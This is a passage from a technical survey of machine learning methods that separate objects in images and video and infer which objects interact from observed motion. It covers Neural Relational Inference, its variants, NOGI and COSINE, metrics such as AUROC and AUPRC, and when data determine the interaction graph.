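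The parts the models found rarely matched those that people had marked. On PACO, the top-down model found only 2.2% of the annotated parts and the bottom-up model 1.7%, counting a part as found if its mask overlapped the annotated one by at least 0.5 on the measure used in mBO. When a model found both a part and its parent object, it connected them correctly at least 96% of the time, but these cases covered fewer than 1% of all annotated parts, so the high figure is little evidence that the models can recover a part-whole graph.

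The extra level still helped somewhat in answering questions about photographs. The top-down model's part slots led to 48.6% correct answers, compared with 47.5% for seven ordinary slots. But DINOv2's ungrouped patch features did better than any of the slot models, at 49.3%, and also produced better image captions. In these tests, at least, grouping lost some information that the language model could have used.

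When objects break or merge, the set of nodes needs to change. If a plate falls and breaks into five pieces, spare slots might capture some of the pieces, but no rule determines which piece should keep the plate's slot. A training objective that rewards consistency between frames may also discourage the slots from changing. When two drops of water merge, either one slot has to become empty or two slots have to share the merged drop. Even if the slots adapt correctly to each new frame, predicting the break in advance is a separate problem, because a graph network block returns the same nodes it received.

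Results on real footage leave it unclear how well slots handle this. Sabri and colleagues show that updating slots in every frame lets their system capture a skateboarder who enters late, but they report no test of objects breaking or merging. The particle simulator GNS avoids the difficulty because its nodes are particles. When two drops merge, every particle remains and only the edges change. But GNS has to be given the particles, which a video does not show.

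### Can segmentation models replace slots?

Segmentation models outline the objects in an image, usually after training on many images with masks. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that these models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. One can cut out each object with its mask and pass it to an ordinary image encoder, which returns one vector per object. The number of objects doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

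One study compared two segmentation models with slot methods on MOVi-C and on MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23 objects. The strongest slot method was FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR further trained on images from these datasets. The segmentation models had not been trained on either dataset.

| Method | MOVi-C, foreground ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, foreground ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
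| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything (SAM) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

HQES needed only 151,000 training images, so scale alone does not explain its success. Its masks were also more useful for recognition than FT-DINOSAUR's. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, a standard image classifier was 83.6% accurate on the most difficult group. Removing everything outside the bird's mask raised this to 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% with HQES's. These figures depend on using the correct label to choose the bird's mask. With a method that did not use the label, the scores were 83.8% and 86.8%. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the relevant object is still a problem.

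*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) also favours supplying the masks. It cites a learned grouping method that puts two objects of the same category together, which makes the method unsuitable for studying how separate objects combine.

One reply is that segmentation models learn what counts as an object from their training masks instead of discovering it. This matters for explaining how infants learn to see objects, or for finding entities in data for which nobody has drawn masks. It matters much less for building a working robot. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to insist on learning without labels, and they note that infants also have motion, depth and other cues that still images lack.

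Another reply concerns what happens after the objects are separated. Rubinstein and colleagues complained that there was little evidence that object-centred methods reduce the need for data. Kapl and colleagues now provide some, but they compared these methods only with dense features, not with vectors made from segmented cut-outs, which might have had the same advantage. Their study is therefore a good argument for giving a model one vector per object, but a weaker one for learning those vectors with slots.

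The two approaches are also becoming less distinct. SAM 2, the video version of Segment Anything, produces a vector of 256 numbers for each object it segments, called an object pointer, and keeps it in memory to help find the object in later frames, which is close to what a slot does. In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) fine-tuned SAM 2 to outline tumours in medical scans and found that the pointers also contained information about the type of cancer, although the model was never trained on that label. Tumour scans are very different from videos of moving objects, so it is unclear whether such pointers would also record what a world model needs, such as mass or velocity. SAM 2 also needs a prompt, such as a box around the object, so a person or another program still has to choose between the wheel and the car.

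## Finding the edges: inferring who influences whom from observed motion

Suppose a tracker has recorded the position and velocity of every ball in a film without ever mixing up two balls, but the springs between them are too thin to see. We then have to infer from the motion which balls are connected (the interaction graph) and what a connection does (the rule).

### Two unknowns at once

Each of N balls might influence any of the other N − 1, so there are N(N − 1) possible directed edges and 2^(N(N−1)) possible graphs. That is about a million graphs for five balls, 10²⁷ for ten and 10²⁹⁸⁰ for a hundred. If influence always runs both ways, as it does along a spring, the exponent halves, which leaves 1,024 graphs for five balls and 35 trillion for ten.

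The size of this space would matter less if the rule were known. Someone who knew the spring rule could calculate the force each possible spring would exert, then look for the combination that explains how the balls accelerate. If the graph were known instead, the rule could be fitted to it, as in the simulators with supplied graphs. With neither, a wrong guess about one leads to a wrong estimate of the other. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this circularity as one of the two main obstacles. The other is that an edge is either present or absent, so training has no gradient to follow between the two states.

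Drawing an edge between two balls whenever their movements are correlated would avoid both problems, but it works badly because balls can move together without sharing a spring. Most neural methods instead look for the graph and the rule that together best predict the motion.

### Neural Relational Inference

*Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Neural Relational Inference (NRI). NRI is a variational autoencoder whose hidden code is the graph. Its encoder turns observed motion into probabilities over possible graphs, and its decoder reconstructs the motion from a graph sampled from those probabilities.

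**The encoder** is itself a graph network. Since it doesn't yet have the true edges, it runs on the complete graph:

1. Turn each ball's whole trajectory into a vector.
2. For every ordered pair of balls, combine their two vectors into an edge vector.
3. For each ball, add up the edge vectors that end at it and compute a new node vector from the sum.
4. For every pair, combine the new node vectors into a vector hᵢⱼ with one score for each edge type, and convert the scores to probabilities.

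After the second step, an edge vector depends on only two balls. If a ball swerves to the right and several balls on that side might have pulled it, this is not enough to tell which one did. The third step adds information about the other balls.

The edge types start without meanings. The spring experiments use two, and training sorts the pairs into them in whatever way helps prediction. Researchers can also reserve one type for "no edge", so that the decoder passes no message along edges of that type.

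**Sampling** turns the probabilities into a graph. Simply drawing a type for each edge would block training, because a small change in a score usually leaves the drawn type unchanged. NRI uses a smooth approximation known as Gumbel-softmax:

zᵢⱼ = softmax( (hᵢⱼ + g) ÷ τ )

Here g contains a random number for each edge type, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose the scores for two types are 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 2.3 and 1.1. With τ = 0.5, the value that Kipf and colleagues used, the sample is about (0.92, 0.08). With τ = 0.1 it would be almost exactly (1, 0). The second type gets the higher total in 12% of draws, which matches its probability. After training, NRI uses discrete edge types.

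**The decoder** predicts the motion from the sampled graph. It has a separate neural network fₖ for each edge type k, and a function f_v shared by all balls:

predicted xⱼ(t + 1) = xⱼ(t) + f_v( Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢⱼₖ fₖ(xᵢ(t), xⱼ(t)) )

The inner sum gives the message for the edge's type, or a weighted mixture of messages while the types are still soft. The outer sum adds the messages from all other balls. Since the formula starts from the current state, the networks only have to learn how that state changes.

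**The objective**, which training maximises, has two terms:

E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the trajectories x from graphs z that the encoder proposes. Apart from a constant, it equals the negative squared prediction error divided by 2σ², where the researchers choose σ² in advance. The second term measures how far the encoder's probabilities q depart from a prior p, the probabilities assumed before seeing the motion. If there are two edge types, equally likely under the prior, this term is 0 for an edge with 50:50 probabilities and ln 2 (about 0.69) for an edge whose type is certain. Moving an edge from 50:50 to certainty therefore improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than 0.69.

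The prior can also favour sparse graphs. If it gives "no edge" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3 for certainty that an edge exists, but only 0.11 for certainty that it doesn't.

### How the decoder can ignore the graph

Kipf and colleagues explain that training the decoder to predict one step from each true state can fail, because over a short enough interval objects move at almost constant velocity whatever is connected to them. A decoder that ignores the edges therefore does only slightly worse than one that uses them.

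Suppose a spring pulls a ball of mass 1 with a constant force of 1, and a time step lasts 0.1. A model that leaves out the spring misplaces the ball by 0.01 after one step. If each further prediction starts from the model's previous one, the error reaches 0.55 after ten steps. The squared error is then about 3,000 times larger, so training on ten-step predictions penalizes the model much more for leaving out the spring.

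NRI therefore trains on its own predictions for ten steps, then returns to a true state and repeats. Using a separate network for each edge type also helps, because a single network that received the type as an extra input could more easily learn to ignore it. Even so, Kipf and colleagues report that much higher learning rates often produced decoders that ignored the graph.

### How many edges NRI recovers

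Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on three simulated systems. In the first, a spring joins each pair of particles with probability 0.5. In the second, every particle has a positive or negative charge, so each pair either attracts or repels. The third consists of oscillators that follow the Kuramoto model, with half the pairs pulling each other's rhythms towards or away from alignment. For each system, they used 50,000 simulations of 49 time steps for training. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose edge type each method identified correctly, where guessing would score about 50%.

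| System | Objects | Correlation (better of two versions) | NRI | Encoder trained on the true graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 5 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Charges | 5 | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Oscillators | 5 | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Springs | 10 | 54.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charges | 10 | 52.7 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators | 10 | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

The most impressive result is for ten particles on springs. Five particles have 1,024 possible spring graphs, so each graph occurs about 49 times in the training data. There are 35 trillion possible graphs for ten particles, so almost every test graph is new. NRI still identified 98.4% of the edges without being given any correct graphs, which is good evidence of combinatorial generalisation.

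NRI did much worse with ten charges or oscillators. The same encoder scores above 94% when it trains on the true graphs (last column), so the trajectories contain enough information. The problem is learning from prediction error alone. Distant charges barely affect each other, so a wrong edge between them adds almost nothing to the decoder's prediction error.

Knowing the correct interaction rule does not always make the graph recoverable, because the rule must also be usable in training. When Kipf and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with the simulator that had generated the data, accuracy was 99.8% for five particles on springs but only 59.6% for five charges. The simulator capped large forces to keep the charges from accelerating without limit at close range. Wherever the cap applied, the gradient was zero, so the encoder received no training signal.

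Two further tests used five particles. In the first, no springs connected them, and NRI classified 98.4% of the pairs correctly even though it had trained only on systems in which about half of the pairs were connected. In the second, each pair had a strong spring, a weak spring or no spring, and a version of NRI with three edge types classified 99.2% correctly.

The inferred graph also improved predictions. For five particles on springs, a decoder that treated every pair alike had a mean squared error of 0.0063 at 20 steps ahead, about 300 times the 0.00002 achieved with the inferred graph. For charged particles, where that decoder can still learn a good deal, the inferred graph reduced the error only from 0.0092 to 0.0071.

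### Edges that depend on one another

NRI's encoder takes the whole scene as input, but its output probabilities treat the edges as independent, so they can miss constraints between edges. With charged particles, for example, if A attracts B and B attracts C, then A and C have the same charge and must repel each other. Ten charges can produce only 512 patterns of attraction and repulsion, but independent edge probabilities cannot rule out any of the trillions of others.

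*Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (Alet, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, in which there is a 40% chance that A influences B and a 60% chance that B influences A, but only one can be true. Treating the two as independent gives a 24% chance that both are true.

Their method keeps a small library of neural networks, one for each kind of edge, and searches for the assignment of networks to edges that best predicts a given scene. It starts with a guess, changes several edges at once, and usually keeps the changes that reduce the error. This search alternates with ordinary training of the networks. The search would otherwise take too long, so a network with the same structure as NRI's encoder learns to suggest promising changes.

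With five charges, this raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.4%, closing about half the gap to the supervised encoder's 95.0%. The method also needed only a fifth to a third as much data as NRI. It takes more computation, because each new scene requires a search, whereas NRI needs one pass through its encoder.

The search can also test hypotheses that training did not include, such as an extra, unrecorded particle. Alet, Weng and colleagues compare this to the discovery of Neptune from its pull on Uranus. In their demonstration, the method estimated a hidden particle's path from the paths of four others, although its networks had been trained with the true edges. Methods for inferring graphs generally assume some record of every entity, according to *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026), which addresses cases where whole trajectories are missing.

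### Several interactions between the same pair

Two particles can be joined by a spring and also carry charges. NRI would need a separate edge type for every combination of interactions, so three independent interactions would require eight types. If it found the spring but missed the charges, its whole prediction for that pair would also count as wrong.

*Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) gives each type of interaction its own layer of the graph, with its own edge types. The decoder adds up the messages from all the layers. The network for springs can then learn from every pair with a spring, whatever else connects them. With springs and charges, this version got both interactions right for 94.0% of pairs, compared with 89.1% for NRI and 25% for guessing. With a third interaction, it scored 63.3% and NRI scored 57.9%, but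 results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

Webb, Day and colleagues also found a new training failure, in which NRI's encoder uses the edges to store a compressed copy of the motion instead of the relations. It can do this because the decoder has to reconstruct the same trajectories that the encoder has just received. Twenty directed edges can hold 20 bits with two edge types and 60 bits with eight, and the soft samples used in training can hold more. The researchers found that the problem got worse as the number of edge types grew.

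To fix this, they give the encoder the first half of each trajectory and have the decoder predict the second half. A compressed copy of the first half is then of little use, but information about the springs still helps because they are the same in both halves. Without this change, edge accuracy was often no better than chance. The fix assumes that the graph stays the same for the whole recording.

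*Discovering Latent Representations of Relations for Interacting Systems* (2021) drops the discrete types. It represents each relation as a vector and uses a single function to process all of them. This suits systems where the number of relation types is unknown, but the result is harder to read as a graph.

### Graphs that change

A spring connects two objects for the whole film, but other relations can change over time. Two players on a sports field, for example, may affect each other only while they are close. *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference* (Graber and Schwing, 2020) extends NRI to predict a separate graph for every time step. During training, an encoder infers the edges from both past and future motion, while a second network learns to predict them from past motion alone. Of these two networks, only the second is needed for forecasting.

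In *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems*, Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves (2021) add the assumption that rotating a whole scene doesn't change which objects influence one another. A network that receives ordinary coordinates has to learn this from examples. Their method, LoCS, describes the scene from each object's own position and direction of travel, so a rotated scene produces the same edge predictions.

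One comparison of the methods used a simulation with three particles. Two move at constant velocity, and the third is pushed away whenever it comes close to one of them. The F1 score combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that a method finds, and 100 is perfect. NRI scored 26.5, the dynamic version 60.8 and LoCS 88.9. NRI's low score is expected because one fixed graph cannot describe a push that lasts only a few frames. The other two methods both allow the graph to change, so the gap between them suggests that a suitable assumption about space can matter nearly as much as one about time.

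In *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020) study simulated relations that change periodically, among other patterns. They examine how accuracy depends on how fast the edges change relative to the length of the stretch of motion used to infer them. A short stretch may contain too little evidence, while a long one may cover several graphs.

### Scoring a ranked list of edges

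Percentage accuracy works when half of the pairs are connected, but most large graphs are sparse. If only 4% of possible edges exist, a method that predicts no edges is 96% accurate. Studies of sparse graphs therefore use each method to rank all possible edges from most to least likely, and score the ranking.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

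**AUPRC** (area under the precision-recall curve) measures how many false edges are mixed in with the true ones near the top of the list. At each true edge, one calculates what share of the edges so far are true, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking again scores 1, but guessing scores only the share of possible edges that exist.

AUROC and AUPRC can differ greatly. A graph of 100 nodes has 9,900 possible directed edges. If 4% of them exist, there are 396 true edges. If a method ranks 396 absent edges first, then all the true ones, then the rest, its AUROC is 0.96 because the true edges still rank above the other 9,108 absent ones. Its AUPRC is 0.31, which better reflects the list's usefulness to a biologist who could test only the top 396 candidates, all of which are absent edges.

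### One encoder for many causal graphs

*Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) applies NRI's design to detecting Granger causality, a problem statisticians have studied for decades. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. Traditional methods test this by fitting a predictive model to one system and examining which inputs the model uses, so they have to fit a new model for each system with different connections.

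Fitting a separate model to each system wastes information when the systems follow the same rule. Löwe and colleagues give the example of recordings from different groups of neurons. The wiring varies, but a neuron affects those it connects to in much the same way in every group. Their method trains one encoder and one decoder on all the recordings, then infers the graph of a new recording without further fitting. The method is called "amortised" because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

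The edges can be interpreted causally only because one edge type means "no edge". The decoder passes no message along edges of this type, so one series can affect the prediction of another only if the encoder has inferred an edge between them. The edges therefore match the definition of Granger causality. They match actual causes only under further conditions, including that no relevant variable is missing.

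Löwe and colleagues used directed connections, whereas Kipf and colleagues' springs were undirected. On five oscillators, their method had an AUROC of 0.952, while the best of six existing methods scored 0.647. On five particles, some of which pull others without being pulled back, it scored 0.999. The existing methods had to work from each test recording separately, so the comparison mostly measures the value of learning the rule from many systems.

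The encoder can be unreliable when there is little training data. One can instead freeze the decoder, treat the new recording's graph as unknown, and adjust the graph until the decoder predicts the recording well. With this adaptation, a model trained on fewer than 50 recordings of the oscillators beat every existing method. This supports the idea that learning the rule is easier than learning to infer a graph from motion in one pass, although both tests had only five nodes.

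### One graph shared by all recordings

Sometimes there is only one graph to find, as when a biologist has many recordings of the same gene network and no interest in other networks. An encoder is then unnecessary, because the graph can be a table of N × N numbers that training adjusts directly. All the recordings help to determine the same numbers, but a different network requires a new table.

NOGI (Neural ODE-based Graph Inference), the method that Sun and colleagues propose, works this way. It starts from a general form for systems in which each node has its own behaviour and also responds to others:

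dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ G(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the rate at which node i's state changes. F is what the node would do alone, G is the influence of one node on another, and Aⱼᵢ is 1 if there is an edge from j to i and 0 otherwise. NOGI replaces the zeros and ones with a table of weights W and the functions with neural networks:

dxᵢ/dt = Ψᵤ( xᵢ, Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Ψₘ(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

Training then repeats four steps:

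1. Start from an observed state and let a numerical solver follow the equation until the time of the next observation.
2. Compare the predicted state with the observed one. The loss is the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of all the weights.
3. Adjust W and both neural networks to reduce the loss.
4. Set any negative weight to zero.

The weights start at random values between 0 and 1 and have no upper limit. The sum in the loss is the sparsity penalty, which pushes a weight towards zero unless the edge improves prediction. The weights have no absolute scale, since halving all of them and doubling every message would leave the predictions the same. Sun and colleagues therefore rank the edges by weight and report AUROC and AUPRC.

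NOGI uses a differential equation to handle gaps between observations. In the chain of four balls, the fourth ball affects the second only through the third. If the camera misses most frames, the fourth ball will have influenced the second by the next picture. A model that jumps from one picture to the next can reproduce this only by adding a direct edge between the two balls, which the true graph doesn't have. NOGI's graph has to represent only the influences that determine the rate of change at each moment. The solver then integrates these rates over time, so the fourth ball's effect reaches the second through the third.

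### NOGI's results at 10 and 100 nodes

Sun and colleagues simulated springs, oscillators, neurons and gene regulation on two kinds of sparse graph: one in which every possible edge is equally likely, and one in which a few hubs have many edges. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over three runs, with equally likely edges before the slash and hubs after it.

| System | NRI, 10 nodes | NOGI, 10 nodes | Best other method, 100 nodes | NOGI, 100 nodes |
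|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.61 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Oscillators | 0.16 / 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gene regulation | 0.14 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Neurons | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.89 |

At 100 nodes, NOGI recovered seven of the eight graphs almost perfectly. It improved little on an earlier method, AIDD, for springs and gene regulation, where AIDD already scored between 0.93 and 1.00, but its gains were large for oscillators and neurons. These results also show why AUROC is not enough. On oscillators with hubs, mutual information, a simple statistical measure of dependence, had an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of 0.13.

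NOGI's weakest result was on ten neurons with hubs, where its AUPRC was 0.71 and another method's was 0.94. The standard deviation between NOGI's runs was 0.50, so training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed badly. Sun and colleagues then took the rule that NOGI had learned from neurons on the other kind of graph, froze it, and trained only the weights, which raised the AUPRC to 1.00. The recordings therefore contained enough information to recover the graph, and the difficulty was in learning the rule and the graph together. A rule learned from ten neurons also raised the score on 100 neurons with hubs from 0.89 to 0.96.

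### Which parts of NOGI matter

To find out which design choices were responsible, Sun and colleagues changed one at a time on graphs of 100 nodes. They also repeated the tests with only every 50th observation of the springs and every 10th observation of the oscillators. These are the AUPRC scores:

| Version | Springs, all observations | Springs, every 50th | Oscillators, all observations | Oscillators, every 10th |
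|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NOGI | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| One jump instead of continuous time | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Weights limited to the range 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Random edge sampling | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Messages that depend only on the sender | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Continuous time, which gives the method its name, made no difference when all the observations were available. It helped when observations of springs were sparse. For oscillators, the gain was small compared with the variation between runs.

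How the method represents the graph mattered much more. Sampling the edges at random with Gumbel-softmax, as NRI does, cut the AUPRC on springs from 1.00 to 0.34. Sun and colleagues found that the randomness interacts badly with the differential equation solver. AIDD also samples edges at random but scored 0.99 on the same kind of graph, so random sampling is not always harmful. Limiting the weights to 1 also hurt, perhaps because larger weights give training more ways to escape a poor solution.

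The strength of the sparsity penalty, λ, needs care, even though the penalty looks almost optional in the table. On 100 neurons, the AUPRC was 1.00 with λ = 10⁻⁹ and 0.08 with λ = 10⁻⁵, while on gene regulation 10⁻⁶ worked best. For the main results, Sun and colleagues set λ separately for each system. Someone studying a real gene network could not check which value gives the right graph, so Sun and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses λ without using the true graph. It trains the model several times for each λ and chooses the value for which the top 4% of edges agree best between runs. In all five settings they tried, this gave a score close to the best available. In four of these settings, 4% of the possible edges were expected to exist, so the rule benefited somewhat from a number that a biologist might not know.

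NOGI assumes one graph for all times and one message function for all edges, which limits what the inferred graph can express. Since the weights cannot be negative, the graph does not show whether one gene promotes or suppresses another. *Fundamental Dynamical Units for Physics-Informed Structural Inference from Perturbation Time-Series* (2026) describes the same limitation in earlier methods that combine graph networks with differential equations, which can recover an edge's direction but not its sign.

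### Why NRI's scores differ so much

NRI identified 98.4% of the spring connections among ten particles in its original test, but its AUPRC was only 0.61 to 0.71 on ten-node spring graphs in Sun and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from using AUPRC on the newer graphs, which are sparse. Sun and colleagues attribute the low scores to NRI inferring a separate graph for each trajectory, whereas all trajectories in their tests come from one graph. Their spring data was a single long trajectory, while the original study used 50,000 simulations.

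This explains why NRI gains nothing from its encoder, but it doesn't fully explain NRI's poor results, because an encoder could in principle return the same correct graph for every trajectory. Other results suggest that NRI can do much better on this kind of task. In *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on sparse 50-node graphs and reported AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for springs, whereas Sun and colleagues reported 0.80 and 0.86 for only ten nodes. On oscillators, NRI's average AUROC in the newer tests ranged from 0.50 to 0.82, with large differences between runs. Its performance apparently depends heavily on the data and settings, so a low score in one comparison is weak evidence against the approach.

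### Restricting the rule to readable formulas

Liang and colleagues' own method, COSINE, also fits one graph to all trajectories, but it replaces the neural networks in the decoder with short formulas. A flexible network can compensate for a false edge by learning a complicated rule that cancels its effect. A formula with few terms is less able to do this.

A large language model proposes a library of possible terms, such as the difference between two states or the sine of that difference. Training then finds the graph and the weight of each term, with a penalty that pushes most term weights towards zero. The language model receives the results and suggests terms to add or remove. The method keeps a new library only if it improves predictions on held-out data.

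Liang and colleagues tested COSINE on six systems and three kinds of graph, all with 50 nodes. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 17 of the 18 cases, with scores from 0.93 to 1.00. They did not report AUPRC, so some of the rankings may have more false edges near the top than a reader would expect from these scores. The choice of language model mattered for harder systems. For gene regulation, the AUROC was close to chance with two 8-billion-parameter models but reached 1.00 with a 20-billion-parameter model.

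For the oscillators, the leading term was the sine of the difference between two phases, which is the correct law. For gene regulation, none of the three leading terms for the influence between genes was correct, although the AUROC on the same graph was 0.996. Several formulas can give similar values over the range of states in the data, and the edges may be easy to identify with any of them. The graph would still be useful to a biologist who wanted to know which genes interact, but predictions for unusually high or low gene activity could be wrong.

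## Why observations may not determine the graph

COSINE ranked the edges of a gene network almost perfectly despite having the wrong rule. Conversely, a model can predict well from the wrong graph.

### Good predictions from a wrong graph

Kipf and colleagues compared NRI's predictions for five charged particles with those of a decoder that received the true graph. Ten steps ahead, NRI's mean squared error was 0.00321, only 6% above the other decoder's 0.00303, although NRI had misclassified about 18% of the edges. Mistakes about distant charges have little effect on the predictions, although more of them become apparent over longer periods. At 20 steps, the gap was 24%.

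Sun and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested NOGI against MTGNN, a forecasting network that learns links between time series only to improve its predictions. On 100 simulated genes, MTGNN had the lowest root mean squared error of all the methods (0.0027, against 0.0036 for NOGI), but its AUROC for the edges was 0.50, which is chance. A version of NOGI given the true graph had a higher error, 0.0105. A likely reason is that each gene in this simulation responds to the average activity of its regulators, and all the genes decline from similar starting levels, so the average over the wrong genes is often close to the average over the right ones.

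A wrong edge does little harm if the model is only used to predict the system's ordinary behaviour. It matters when someone changes the system, for example by cutting a spring or switching off a gene, because the model will then predict effects in the wrong places.

### When data are enough

A graph is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, it is the only graph compatible with the data. Identifiability therefore does not depend on the method used to infer the graph. Training NRI's encoder on the true graphs removed most of its errors on charged particles, so most of those errors were not due to a lack of identifiability. *Learning effective models from network dynamics data with multiple initial conditions* (2026) also distinguishes structural identifiability, which concerns ideal data, from practical identifiability, which concerns what a particular method can recover from limited, noisy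 data.

Suppose node 3 may receive influence from nodes 1 and 2, and always settles where

x₃ = a x₁ + b x₂

The strengths a and b are unknown, and a strength of 0 means there is no edge. In one experiment, x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₃ settles at 2. So a + b = 2, which fits two edges of strength 1, but also a single edge of strength 2 from either node. Repeating the experiment with x₁ and x₂ both at 2 gives x₃ = 4, so 2a + 2b = 4, which is the same equation doubled. A third experiment with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gives x₃ = 3, so 2a + b = 3. Combined with the first equation, this leaves only one solution, a = b = 1.

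*Variational Physics-Informed Ansatz for Reconstructing Hidden Interaction Networks from Steady States* (2025) proves a general version of this. The theorem has three conditions:

- The researcher knows how each node behaves alone and what form each possible influence takes.
- The only unknowns are strengths that multiply these known influences.
- The system has settled into a steady state in every experiment.

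Each experiment then provides one linear equation per node. Let H be the coefficient matrix of these equations, with one column for each of the E candidate strengths. The data determine the strengths uniquely if and only if rank(H) = E, where the rank is the number of independent equations. If the rank is lower, some nonzero change v in the strengths satisfies Hv = 0, so adding v to one solution gives another. In the example, the equations from the first two experiments have rank 1, and v = (1, −1) moves strength from one edge to the other without changing any prediction.

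E counts all candidate edges, including those that turn out not to exist. A network of 100 nodes has 9,900 candidates, and each experiment adds at most 100 equations, so someone who can't rule out any edges in advance needs at least 99 experiments.

The rule is often unknown too. Liu, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems*, prove that data can determine the graph and a shared rule together if the rule is a weighted sum of functions chosen beforehand. Their main condition is, in essence, that any two different combinations of graph and rule produce measurably different motion. As in NOGI, the edge weights have no absolute scale, so Liu and colleagues set one by requiring the squares of each node's incoming weights to add up to 1. This excludes nodes with no incoming edges.

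### Observations too far apart

Take a chain in which node 1 drives node 2 and node 2 drives node 3:

dx₁/dt = 0,  dx₂/dt = x₁,  dx₃/dt = x₂

Node 1 has no direct influence on node 3. Now suppose a camera records the nodes once every D seconds. Between two pictures, x₁ stays constant, x₂ grows steadily, and x₃ accumulates the growing x₂. The exact updates are

x₂(t + D) = x₂(t) + D x₁(t)

x₃(t + D) = x₃(t) + D x₂(t) + (D²/2) x₁(t)

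The last term looks like an edge from node 1 to node 3.

| Interval D | Real edge, 2 to 3 (D) | Apparent edge, 1 to 3 (D²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

A method that learns the change from one picture to the next could discard the false edge at D = 0.1, because that edge is twenty times weaker than the real one. At D = 2 the two edges are equally strong, and at D = 4 the false edge is stronger.

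Someone who knew that the system follows a linear differential equation could still recover the chain from these updates. In other systems, the sampling destroys the information needed to recover the graph. If two nodes drive each other in a regular cycle and the camera takes one picture per cycle, every picture is identical. Two unconnected nodes that never change would produce the same pictures.

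Zambelli, D'Andrea and De Domenico (2026), in *Resolving Structural Uncertainty in Stochastic Dynamical Systems via Ensemble-Based Bayesian Inference*, measured the effect on simulated networks. As the interval between observations grew, their method still found most of the true edges but added more false ones. Extra data made this worse because it made slight errors in the one-step model detectable, and the method added false edges to fit them. A more exact formula for the step did about as well as a simple one, presumably because both treat the input from other nodes as constant between observations and so miss effects that pass through a third node.

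Very short intervals also cause a problem, because they amplify measurement errors when velocity is calculated from positions. If each recorded position has a typical error of 0.01, the calculated velocity has an error of about 0.14 when the positions are 0.1 seconds apart and about 1.4 when they are 0.01 seconds apart. Zambelli and colleagues accordingly got their best results at intermediate intervals. For some systems, even a little noise can prevent methods from recovering the graph, whatever the interval. On simulated neurons, all three methods that Sun and colleagues tested failed to recover the graph even when the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise.

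### Entities nobody recorded

Suppose an unrecorded node z affects node a after one second and node b after two:

a(t) = z(t − 1),  b(t) = z(t − 2)

It follows that b(t) = a(t − 1). Past values of a predict b perfectly, so a Granger causality test will produce an edge from a to b, even though pushing a would not move b. If z were recorded and a had some random variation of its own, z would be the better predictor and the false edge would disappear.

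*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* measures how much hidden entities reduce the accuracy of the inferred graph. NRI received the trajectories of five particles while one to five others were hidden. The paper's method, SIHA, estimates the missing trajectories, infers a graph from all the trajectories, uses the graph to improve the estimates, and repeats. The table shows the percentage of edges between visible particles that each method classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

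| System | NRI, 1 hidden | NRI, 5 hidden | SIHA, 1 hidden | SIHA, 5 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 89.7 | 68.8 | 99.7 | 93.1 |
| Charges | 71.4 | 59.0 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
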